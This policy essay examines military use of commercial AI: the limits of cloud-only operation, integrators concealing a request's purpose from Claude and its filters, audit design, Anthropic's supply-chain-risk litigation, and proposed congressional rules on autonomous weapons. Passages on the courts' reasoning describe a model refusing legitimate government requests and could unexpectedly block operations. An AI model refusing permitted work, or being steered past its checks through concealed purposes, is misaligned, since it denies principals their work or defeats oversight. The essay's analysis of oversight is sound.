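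A company that runs its model only on its own cloud can keep changing the filters and perhaps cut off a user. OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only system cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because those need a model on board. This is largely right for a drone that must keep flying after jamming cuts its radio link.

Cloud-only operation is a less convincing safeguard against weapons that stay connected. Software that turns an order into instructions for a swarm doesn't have to be aboard any of the drones. A model in a data centre could also choose targets hours before launch and pass the list to simpler software on the weapon. Cloud-only operation therefore rules out only some designs for autonomous weapons, and the company must rely on its filters and contract for the rest.

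### What classified networks and integrators hide

Anthropic cannot read what military users ask Claude on classified networks, and a company that builds Claude into its own software can also hide the purpose of a request from Claude. For example, Palantir's software could ask Claude to compare two lists of buildings without mentioning that one is a list of targets. Claude could not then refuse the request because of its purpose, and a filter could not block it for that reason either. An officer using Maven might not know which model had done the comparison.

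Going through an integrator also complicates the contract. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Claude reached the Pentagon both through Palantir and through a direct pilot programme for analysing images and other intelligence. In the pilot programme, Anthropic could negotiate terms directly with the Pentagon. When a model comes through an integrator, the developer's rules apply to military users only if the integrator includes them in its own contract and enforces them. OpenAI's experience with Microsoft's licence in 2023 shows how a developer's rule can fail when another company supplies the model.

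The Pentagon also has an incomplete view of the AI it uses. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether it has enough data on proprietary systems to monitor their performance. Commanders know what happened in an operation, but they don't know why the model gave a particular answer. The developer knows how it trained the model but can't see what soldiers do with it. After a bad strike, investigators would need records from the developer, the integrator and the command to find out what the AI contributed.

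Suppliers can still know something about how the military plans to use their models. Under the July 2025 agreements, the Pentagon could brief all four companies on its missions, threats and plans for AI, partly so that they could develop better products. A company that has received such briefings can't credibly claim to know nothing about what its model is for. But it would not learn from a briefing on planned uses whether officers used the model in a particular strike. Amodei said he did not know this about Minab.

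### Engineers on site and audits

OpenAI presents its engineers as an additional safeguard, saying that staff with security clearance will be "in the loop". But under the February amendment, their job is to help government employees set up and use the system, and they can work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. An engineer there might notice that officers are approving targets without opening the evidence. But the engineer is also supposed to make the product useful to those officers, and may find it awkward to report them.

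Secrecy also limits what such an engineer can do. Even with security clearance, an engineer may not be allowed to see every operation, and one who learns about a forbidden use cannot freely describe it to managers who lack clearance. It is also unclear what OpenAI's leaders would do with the information. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff in March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

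An audit by independent inspectors would avoid the engineers' conflict of interest. Inspectors could compare a random sample of requests with what the military did next. If one request in 1,000 broke the rules, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. The inspectors would still have to recognise it, which might require records from Palantir's software and the unit that carried out the strike. An army that controls those records could also keep an operation out of the sample.

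Microsoft's investigation shows that auditors can find useful evidence without reading secret files. The company said it had reviewed its own business records, not the Israeli military's data, and had found evidence of how much cloud storage in the Netherlands Israel's defense ministry was using. A large archive of phone calls can show up in such records because it takes up so much space. Misuse of a chatbot would be much harder to detect this way, because a request for a list of targets takes up no more space than a request for a travel form. The investigation was also prompted by a newspaper article rather than a routine check.

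### Whether withdrawal still works as a threat

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. To do so, it would first have to discover the violation, then be willing to lose the business and accept that the military might continue with another company's model.

The Pentagon is making that last step easier. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because another supplier's model might overtake it. Staff who log on to GenAI.mil can now choose between Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Using several suppliers makes sense for any large customer, but it also weakens each supplier's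 threat to leave.

Reflection, one of the companies with a deal for classified networks, makes open-weight models, according to DW. If the Pentagon keeps its own copies of such models, it can continue to use them even if every supplier withdraws. They may be worse than the best commercial models, so the military could still lose some speed or accuracy if suppliers withdrew.

A supplier has the most power to insist on terms before the military depends on its model and before rivals accept weaker terms. Both had already happened when Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon broke down in February 2026. Claude was deeply integrated into military systems and hard to remove, but xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" and the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to do the same. The Pentagon was therefore in a position to punish Anthropic as well as replace it.

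## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans for about a year before it asked the company to drop them. In the autumn of 2025, the two sides began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon said it now wanted the right to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had both sides' emails, and her August 2026 ruling describes in detail what happened next.

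### From the January instruction to the February deadline

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The instruction left Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, little room to make an exception.

Michael and Amodei traded emails and draft clauses from early December until 4 March. Amodei argued that Claude's training and test results did not make it safe for either use, and said his proposals came from knowing how the models fail. Both sides were blunter in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The press quoted Hegseth as saying he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

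Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

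Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, mainly so that the government could have its own orders filled first. Making a steel mill sell the army a product it already makes is a fairly ordinary use of the act. It is much less clear that the act could force a developer to sell on terms it has rejected, or to retrain a model, and Hegseth never tried to use it for either purpose.

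Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile, because a government that suspects a company of planning sabotage would be unlikely to force it to supply the military. A defender of Hegseth could answer that both threats were meant to stop a supplier's rules from binding the military. That answer is reasonable, but it treats the dispute as one over contract terms, and the government later had to persuade judges that it was about a security risk.

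On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that nobody who did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*.

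### The designations of 3 March

After the announcement, Michael finished a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws on 3 March. Anthropic received the news on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat" during the negotiations. He said the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and questioned how the military used its technology during an operation. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a battle.

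Some of this was badly supported. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Michael later said he meant an offer to consider exceptions to the red lines by telephone, but Anthropic disputes his account of that offer.

The complaint about the operation was better supported. An Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about Claude's part in the Maduro raid, and Anthropic itself gave the appeals court press reports that described the company as raising concerns. This fits poorly with Amodei's public statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, though he had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to this one.

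On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by early September. (The appeals court dates the order to 6 March.) The order also applied to contractors.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, because the two laws send challenges to different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
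|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who heard the challenge | A federal trial court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington, which alone may review it |
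| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Both laws require the government to show that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. Neither lets Hegseth ban defence contractors from all dealings with a company, and the government's lawyers conceded this. Hegseth had not withdrawn that part of his announcement when Lin ruled.

### Why Judge Lin found retaliation

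Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them. Lin reasoned that if being stubborn in a negotiation made a vendor a potential "adversary", the word would no longer limit whom the Pentagon could exclude. She also found that the files contained no real discussion of milder measures, even though the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude.

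Her free-speech ruling goes further. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for criticising it, so the court had to decide whether Anthropic's criticism was a substantial motive for the punishment. Michael's memo listed the company's behaviour in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Before the dispute became public, nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

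The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the government's lawyers said they feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. She took this as an admission that accepting the terms would not have saved Anthropic. That inference is weak because Hegseth had told the company to sign or be designated, and it could probably have avoided designation by signing.

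Lin is more convincing about how broad the punishment was. Doubts about Claude in military systems can't explain why the Department of Veterans Affairs had to stop using it, or why a firm that sells boots to the army could not use it for payroll. The government also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos after calling the company a threat.

She also found that the government should have heard Anthropic's side first. The company could then have explained that it cannot reach a model on a classified network, and the Pentagon might have dropped its main charge. The government's lawyers did not defend that charge later in the case. According to Huamani, they argued instead at a July hearing that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would hardware.

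### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

The appeals court in Washington had given an early sign of its view on 8 April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. The quotation comes from *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case.

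Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the final opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Katsas noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He read "manipulate" to cover this even if the company means well. The definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

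Anthropic's best technical argument was that it cannot interfere with a model once the Pentagon has it. Katsas accepted that there might be no remote off switch, but said the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It will want newer versions, and Anthropic decides how to train each of them. He also reasoned that Hegseth did not have to take milder measures, such as examining every contractor's use of Claude, and was entitled to cut ties with Anthropic completely.

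The court agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the court's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Katsas also gave Hegseth's insults less weight than Lin did, because such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether the government acted lawfully.

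Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon had given it no advance notice. The court held that any breach of the 2018 law's notice rules was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, replied to them, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June. The court also rejected the constitutional version of the complaint, holding that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after excluding it instead of before.

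Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought it should mean something similarly hostile and deceptive. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She did not need to rule on free speech because she had already decided that the law did not authorise the exclusion.

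Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "supply-chain risk". The majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where its 2010 wording was "an adversary". But that change may only have widened the range of possible saboteurs, since an insider who sells secrets need not be a foreign adversary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements showed which threats it had in mind.

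### Can both rulings be right?

The two courts' conclusions about the two laws can both be right. The narrower law covers adversaries, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about it. The broader law covers anyone who might manipulate a product, so it can apply to a company that the narrower one does not.

The courts' disagreement over free speech is harder to explain, because both considered the same posts and Michael's memo. Part of it comes from the different actions they were reviewing. The appeals court reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and Anthropic's refusal to sign is an obvious reason for the Pentagon to stop using its products. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, which the failed negotiation explains much less well.

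Even so, the memo is a problem for the majority because it explicitly says that the risk grew when Anthropic took the dispute to the press. Katsas's chronology is good evidence that Anthropic would have kept its contract if it had signed, but it doesn't show that a company that refused in private would have received the same label.

### Could a supplier's limits make an operation fail?

Hegseth's side raised the possibility that a heavily restricted model could shut down unexpectedly and an important operation could fail, which the majority called a "deeply sobering prospect" in a passage that Defense News quotes. This could happen without any bad faith. For example, an officer might ask for the fastest way to disable a city's power supply before a raid, and the model might treat the request as terrorism.

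The Pentagon tests every version before using it, a fact Lin relied on, but testing would not catch every such refusal, especially if they were rare. If a new version wrongly refused one military request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts would miss the problem about 90% of the time. At a million requests a day, the model would wrongly refuse about 100.

The argument is less about Anthropic's red lines than it seems. The red lines were in the contract, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. They could still have caused trouble if a commander had stopped to ask a lawyer whether a mission counted as "lethal autonomous warfare". A clearer definition, or an agreement to leave disputes until after an operation, would have prevented much of that trouble. Some of the refusals that government users had met were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention,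 which was using the ordinary commercial Claude.

Other suppliers' models can also refuse unexpectedly. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". OpenAI says it runs its own filters on military requests and can update them, so it seems better able than Anthropic to interrupt an operation.

Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets by themselves. The Pentagon's lawyers and the two judges in the majority came close to agreeing that the models are unreliable. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". A test of 1,000 prompts would probably miss a model that attacks the wrong vehicle once in 10,000 decisions. If the Pentagon can't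 be sure that a model will follow orders, it has a reason not to let that model fire weapons.

The reliability argument doesn't settle who should decide. The Pentagon could accept that models are unreliable and still insist on judging for itself when one is good enough, as it does with missiles. The argument is also weaker for surveillance. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but a better model could fix that. He would presumably still object, because his main complaint is that the law is out of date.

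### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motives, and that one sentence about urgency was not enough to skip the notice Congress required. It also objects that an American company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups. Its free speech argument relies on Hegseth's own words and on Lin's finding.

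Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have urged the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. But full appeals courts rehear very few cases, and three examples aren't enough to tell how often the court declined.

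Lin's ruling may not last either. The government had already appealed against her temporary order of 26 March, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal against her final decision too.

For now, the two rulings leave Anthropic shut out of the Pentagon's systems, including as a subcontractor. Other agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it in their civilian business. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports Michael's statement that the company was still a designated risk for his department and the defence industry, and he was right on that narrow point.

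### What Anthropic lost and how long removal took

Anthropic's most certain loss was the Pentagon's business, including an agreement worth up to $200 million. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, also began dropping Claude within days of Trump's order. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

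Anthropic probably lost much less revenue than it forecast in court, though nobody outside the company can calculate the loss. The company has said the affair cost it billions of dollars. In Lin's court it forecast that it would lose "multiple billions" of its 2026 revenue if the full ban stood, but her order stopped most of the ban after a month. The government also pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring. By April officials and contractors were reportedly using Claude again, according to *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an opinion article in National Review.

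OpenAI, Google, xAI and others took over the classified work. Moving it took eight months, according to the BBC, longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had allowed. That would put the end of the move around the end of October. Lin's temporary order may have slowed the move, although it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said its work had moved to other models months before September, but according to some reports it was still using Claude in the autumn. Both could be true if most users had switched but a few of Palantir's custom applications still relied on Claude. Either way, the Pentagon continued for at least half a year to use a product it had called an unacceptable threat, including in the war with Iran. Any large organisation needs time to replace software, but an army that truly expected sabotage would surely have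 moved faster or switched the model off.

### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic showed that a supplier can refuse the Pentagon's terms. The company kept both red lines, and Hegseth did not force it to hand over an unrestricted Claude. It could refuse partly because most of its customers are civilians. A firm that depends on military contracts, as many arms makers do, would have found refusing much harder.

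How severely the state can punish a company for refusing depends heavily on which measures survive in court. A company of Anthropic's size can bear losing the Pentagon as a customer. Hegseth's ban on defence contractors doing business with Anthropic was far more dangerous, because large technology companies tend to be defence contractors. Read literally, the ban would have stopped Amazon from hosting Claude for anyone. Lin's ruling on the ban, which the government barely contested, may therefore matter more to the next company that refuses than whether either designation survives.

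The refusal did much less to limit the Pentagon, because Anthropic's rivals were ready to supply it on looser terms. The publicity may have had some effect. On 2 March, OpenAI tightened its clause on surveillance of Americans after days of criticism, provoked partly by the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit's decision also affects the companies that signed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. Every developer trains its models to refuse something, and under the majority's reading that could be enough to count as one. Henderson similarly argued that if whichever company replaced Anthropic ever wanted to restrict how the Pentagon used its model, it would have to give in or risk being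 treated as a national security threat itself.

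## Can legislation bind the military and its suppliers?

The Pentagon can replace a supplier that insists on limits, but a limit in a statute applies whichever company supplies the model. A statute would also narrow contracts that allow "any lawful use" without any negotiation, because they permit only what the law permits. If Congress banned the military from using AI to build profiles of Americans out of purchased data, those contracts would no longer permit it once the ban took effect. Congress has passed no such ban. Most current rules on military AI are either very general or written by the Pentagon itself.

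### The rules in force

The law of armed conflict applies to a strike planned with AI just as it does to any other. Commanders may attack only military targets, must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must call off an attack if they expect excessive civilian deaths. These duties fall on people, so an officer cannot delegate them to Maven. But the American military mostly enforces these duties on itself, since it investigates its own strikes and the United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court.

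Directive 3000.09 is more specific. Basumallik and colleagues explain that three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before troops use the weapon in operations, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Emil Michael, who argued against Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons, is the under secretary for research and engineering and so helps decide which of these weapons go ahead.

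Some defensive weapons that an operator supervises, such as the Phalanx gun, don't need this approval. Maven doesn't need it either, because the directive covers weapons, not software that proposes targets to a person. The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy therefore places few limits on the software that American forces used throughout the Iran campaign.

If there is an "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. Section 1061 of the 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. Earlier acts require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and annual reports until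 the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

These duties inform Congress but don't let it stop anything. At the pace of the Iran campaign, American forces could strike about 10,000 targets before a waiver notice was due. Basumallik and colleagues also suggest requiring an update when a waiver lasts longer than estimated, which section 1061 does not require.

The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. On 5 June 2026 Trump issued a national security memorandum ordering Hegseth to update it by 3 September and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", which could mean stricter rules or just quicker approvals. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline. He must brief the committees on any change but doesn't need their consent.

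### Standards the Pentagon has to write for itself

Other parts of the 2026 act require the Pentagon to write standards but don't specify how strict they should be. Under section 1533, a team of officials has until June 2027 to produce a framework for assessing AI models, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, so the military could adopt and replace several generations before the assessments are due.

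The act counts a system as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. Maven easily qualifies, but a planning tool with 300 users at one headquarters might not, even if it were used for more dangerous work.

For suppliers, Section 1513 requires a framework of security practices against threats such as insiders and tampering with training data. The Pentagon must then impose the framework on AI contractors through its purchasing rules or similar action, and in doing so must weigh the security benefits against the drawback of slowing AI down. The act also bans certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's. Congress can evidently write a firm rule when it knows what it wants to exclude, but nothing in the act about how the military uses American models is nearly as firm.

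### What the Senate committee proposed for 2027

Congress passes a defense act every year, which makes it one of the few reliable routes for new rules. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act with a detailed set of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main requirements:

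- Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.
- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, and stop it or take manual control.
- Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.
- The Pentagon must test systems in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.
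- A repository must collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not make a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law, which would stop Hegseth from abolishing it by memo. It supports military AI, urging the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Senator Mark Kelly also added a provision to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

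"Appropriate" human judgment has never been clearly defined. The requirements for supervision and intervention would make the term more specific but still leave difficult cases. A drone cut off by jamming can't receive an order to stop, so a strict reading of the requirements might prevent it from choosing a target when autonomy is most useful to an army. A looser reading might accept a timer that ends the attack after ten minutes.

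If Maven had kept records of target selection, investigators of the Minab strike could have seen whether it proposed the school and which database entry it used. The incident repository might have been less useful, because if the software worked as designed on a wrong entry, the command could have recorded the strike as an intelligence error and left it out.

The nuclear ban would still allow AI to interpret warning data or help choose nuclear targets. A week earlier, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning the use of AI for targeting.

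### The House text and the compromise

The House committee's version asked for much less. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it gave the Pentagon a year after enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons, compared with the 90 days in Trump's memorandum. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. These requirements could make it easier to hold an officer responsible, but they wouldn't ensure that the officer had enough time or information to make a good decision.

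The Senate version left another gap because it didn't directly address the existing waivers. If the compromise combined the Senate's rules with a broad waiver, the deputy secretary might be able to set aside many of those rules for a particular weapon.

Both versions depended on a bill that other disputes had delayed. In June, House leaders tied it to an unrelated bill on voter registration, and the House rejected that plan by 224 votes to 198. Two weeks later the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its own version of the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to LegiScan's *US HB8800* (2026).

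On 8 December the House released a compromise text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its first two titles contain sections on deputy directors for the testing office, autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, and a "test and evaluation repository". The repository was a central record of test facilities in the House Armed Services Committee's earlier section of the same name, and is not the Senate's incident repository.

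We have not confirmed whether the later titles keep the Senate's rules on human judgment, intervention, target records, incidents and nuclear launch, or the House's rule on command responsibility. The June draft does not establish that any of them will become law.

### A duty to test, with a third of the money

The Senate draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking that these systems work in realistic conditions. Congress created this office in 1983 so that someone other than the people buying a weapon would judge it. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half. The Pentagon later proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds, in a budget request made the same year as the Senate draft.

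A cut of that size matters because rare faults take many trials to find. Suppose a targeting system picks the wrong vehicle once in 10,000 decisions. Testers would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. With a third of the money and the same cost per trial, they could run only 10,000, and the chance would fall to about 63%. They would also have more systems to test.

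Simulations could make trials cheaper, but the draft calls for realistic conditions and adaptive opponents, which usually means expensive field exercises with people trying to fool the system. Congress sets the budget, so it can reject the cut. But the defense act only authorises spending, and separate appropriations acts provide the money, so Congress could require the trials and then fail to fund them.

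The draft might also weaken the office's independence. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the bill permits a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. A summary by PolicyRisk, which may not be reliable, describes the head of that command as the main authority for operational tests of such systems. If that is right, a commander who wants a weapon could also decide whether it works.

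### Rival bills and remaining gaps

Several Democrats proposed stricter or more specific rules. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it could cover drones that only guide themselves to a target a pilot has chosen. Elissa Slotkin's bill would set a standard for error rates. Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam wrote another bill, and the Senate committee used substantial parts of it.

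How much each of these bills covers will depend on its definitions. Senate bill 4656, also before the U.S. Congress, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets after activation, even if an operator supervises it. The Pentagon therefore couldn't avoid the rules just by giving someone a stop button. But software that recommends a target would again fall outside the definition, however quickly people approved its recommendations.

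Just Security sees important gaps in how the Senate proposals protect civilians. One gap, clear from Minab, is that none of the requirements the Arms Control Association describes would oblige an officer to check a target against a source other than AI. A bipartisan House bill from July would require that check. The committee's draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), includes sourcing requirements for AI outputs, which could help a reviewer trace a summary to the original reports. It also calls for a report on the Pentagon's progress in reducing civilian harm, but that won't replace the staff Hegseth cut.

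The committee's text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. A narrower law could close the gap that Amodei complained about. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never did. The act would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Such a law would protect Americans regardless of which AI model, if any, an analyst used.

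The argument for legislating cautiously is that a detailed statute can become obsolete or stop soldiers from defending themselves. These risks justify exceptions for defensive weapons and perhaps short waivers, but they are a poor argument against requiring record-keeping or testing. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues for strong rules in the 2027 act.

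### Why Europe's AI law exempts armies

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The main legal reason is that national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The act also treats international law as a better framework for regulating weapons.

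The act classes software that helps decide who receives welfare benefits as high-risk, and requires records, human oversight and accuracy checks. But a European army could use software that scores people as targets without meeting any of those requirements. National law and the law of armed conflict would still apply, though an AI regulator would have no role.

The exemption covers uses rather than companies. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to civilians in Europe must still follow the act's rules for that model, even if it also has military customers. If police later use an army's software for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies to that use. A version that only armies use can stay outside the act, so a company can reduce the act's effect on its military models by separating them more fully from its civilian ones.

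The EU has been stricter about what it funds. Its European Defence Fund cannot finance lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people, though it can finance defences against them. Member states can still buy such weapons with their own money.

Other governments also tend to leave military AI to their defence ministries. Britain relies on a policy that its Ministry of Defence can change, much as the Pentagon can change its directive. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public, so they don't restrict a model that an army uses internally.

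### Statutes and company red lines compared

| | Statute | Company red line |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress, usually with the president's signature | Company leaders, if the Pentagon accepts the term |
| Who can check | Congressional committees, auditors and inspectors with access to secrets | Often nobody outside the military |
| How long it lasts | Until Congress changes it or it expires | Until the company or the contract changes |
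| What happens on breach | Hearings, lost funding or sometimes prosecution | The company can complain, sue or stop supplying |

A statute avoids the objection that companies have no right to make military policy. Michael says that Congress should write the laws, so he can't object that a statutory ban was written by people nobody elected. Companies can act faster than Congress, though. Anthropic's two red lines applied to the Pentagon for about a year while Congress had passed no equivalent. Developers also know more than legislators about how their models fail, and Congress could use that knowledge without giving them a veto.

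Congress is much better placed than Anthropic to check what happens on a classified network. Its committees can question commanders in closed session and demand documents that the company will never see. But they depend on the Pentagon to answer, as the unpublished Minab inquiry shows. Inspectors can examine records themselves, but Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, so their independence isn't secure.

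Laws tend to last longer than company promises. Google could drop its ban on AI for weapons without anyone else's approval, whereas repealing a law takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and usually the president's agreement. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to update it. That would reduce the risk of outdated rules, but opponents could end the limits by blocking a new law.

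Congress dealt with a similar problem in interrogation. In 2005 it restricted military interrogators to the techniques in an Army manual, which turned an internal document into a legal limit. The military could still have rewritten the manual, so ten years later Congress required it to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. Congress could do the same with Directive 3000.09, so the public would see any weaker version before commanders could rely on it. President George W. Bush signed the 2005 law while reserving his powers as commander in chief, and a president could make the same reservation about autonomous weapons. But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces.

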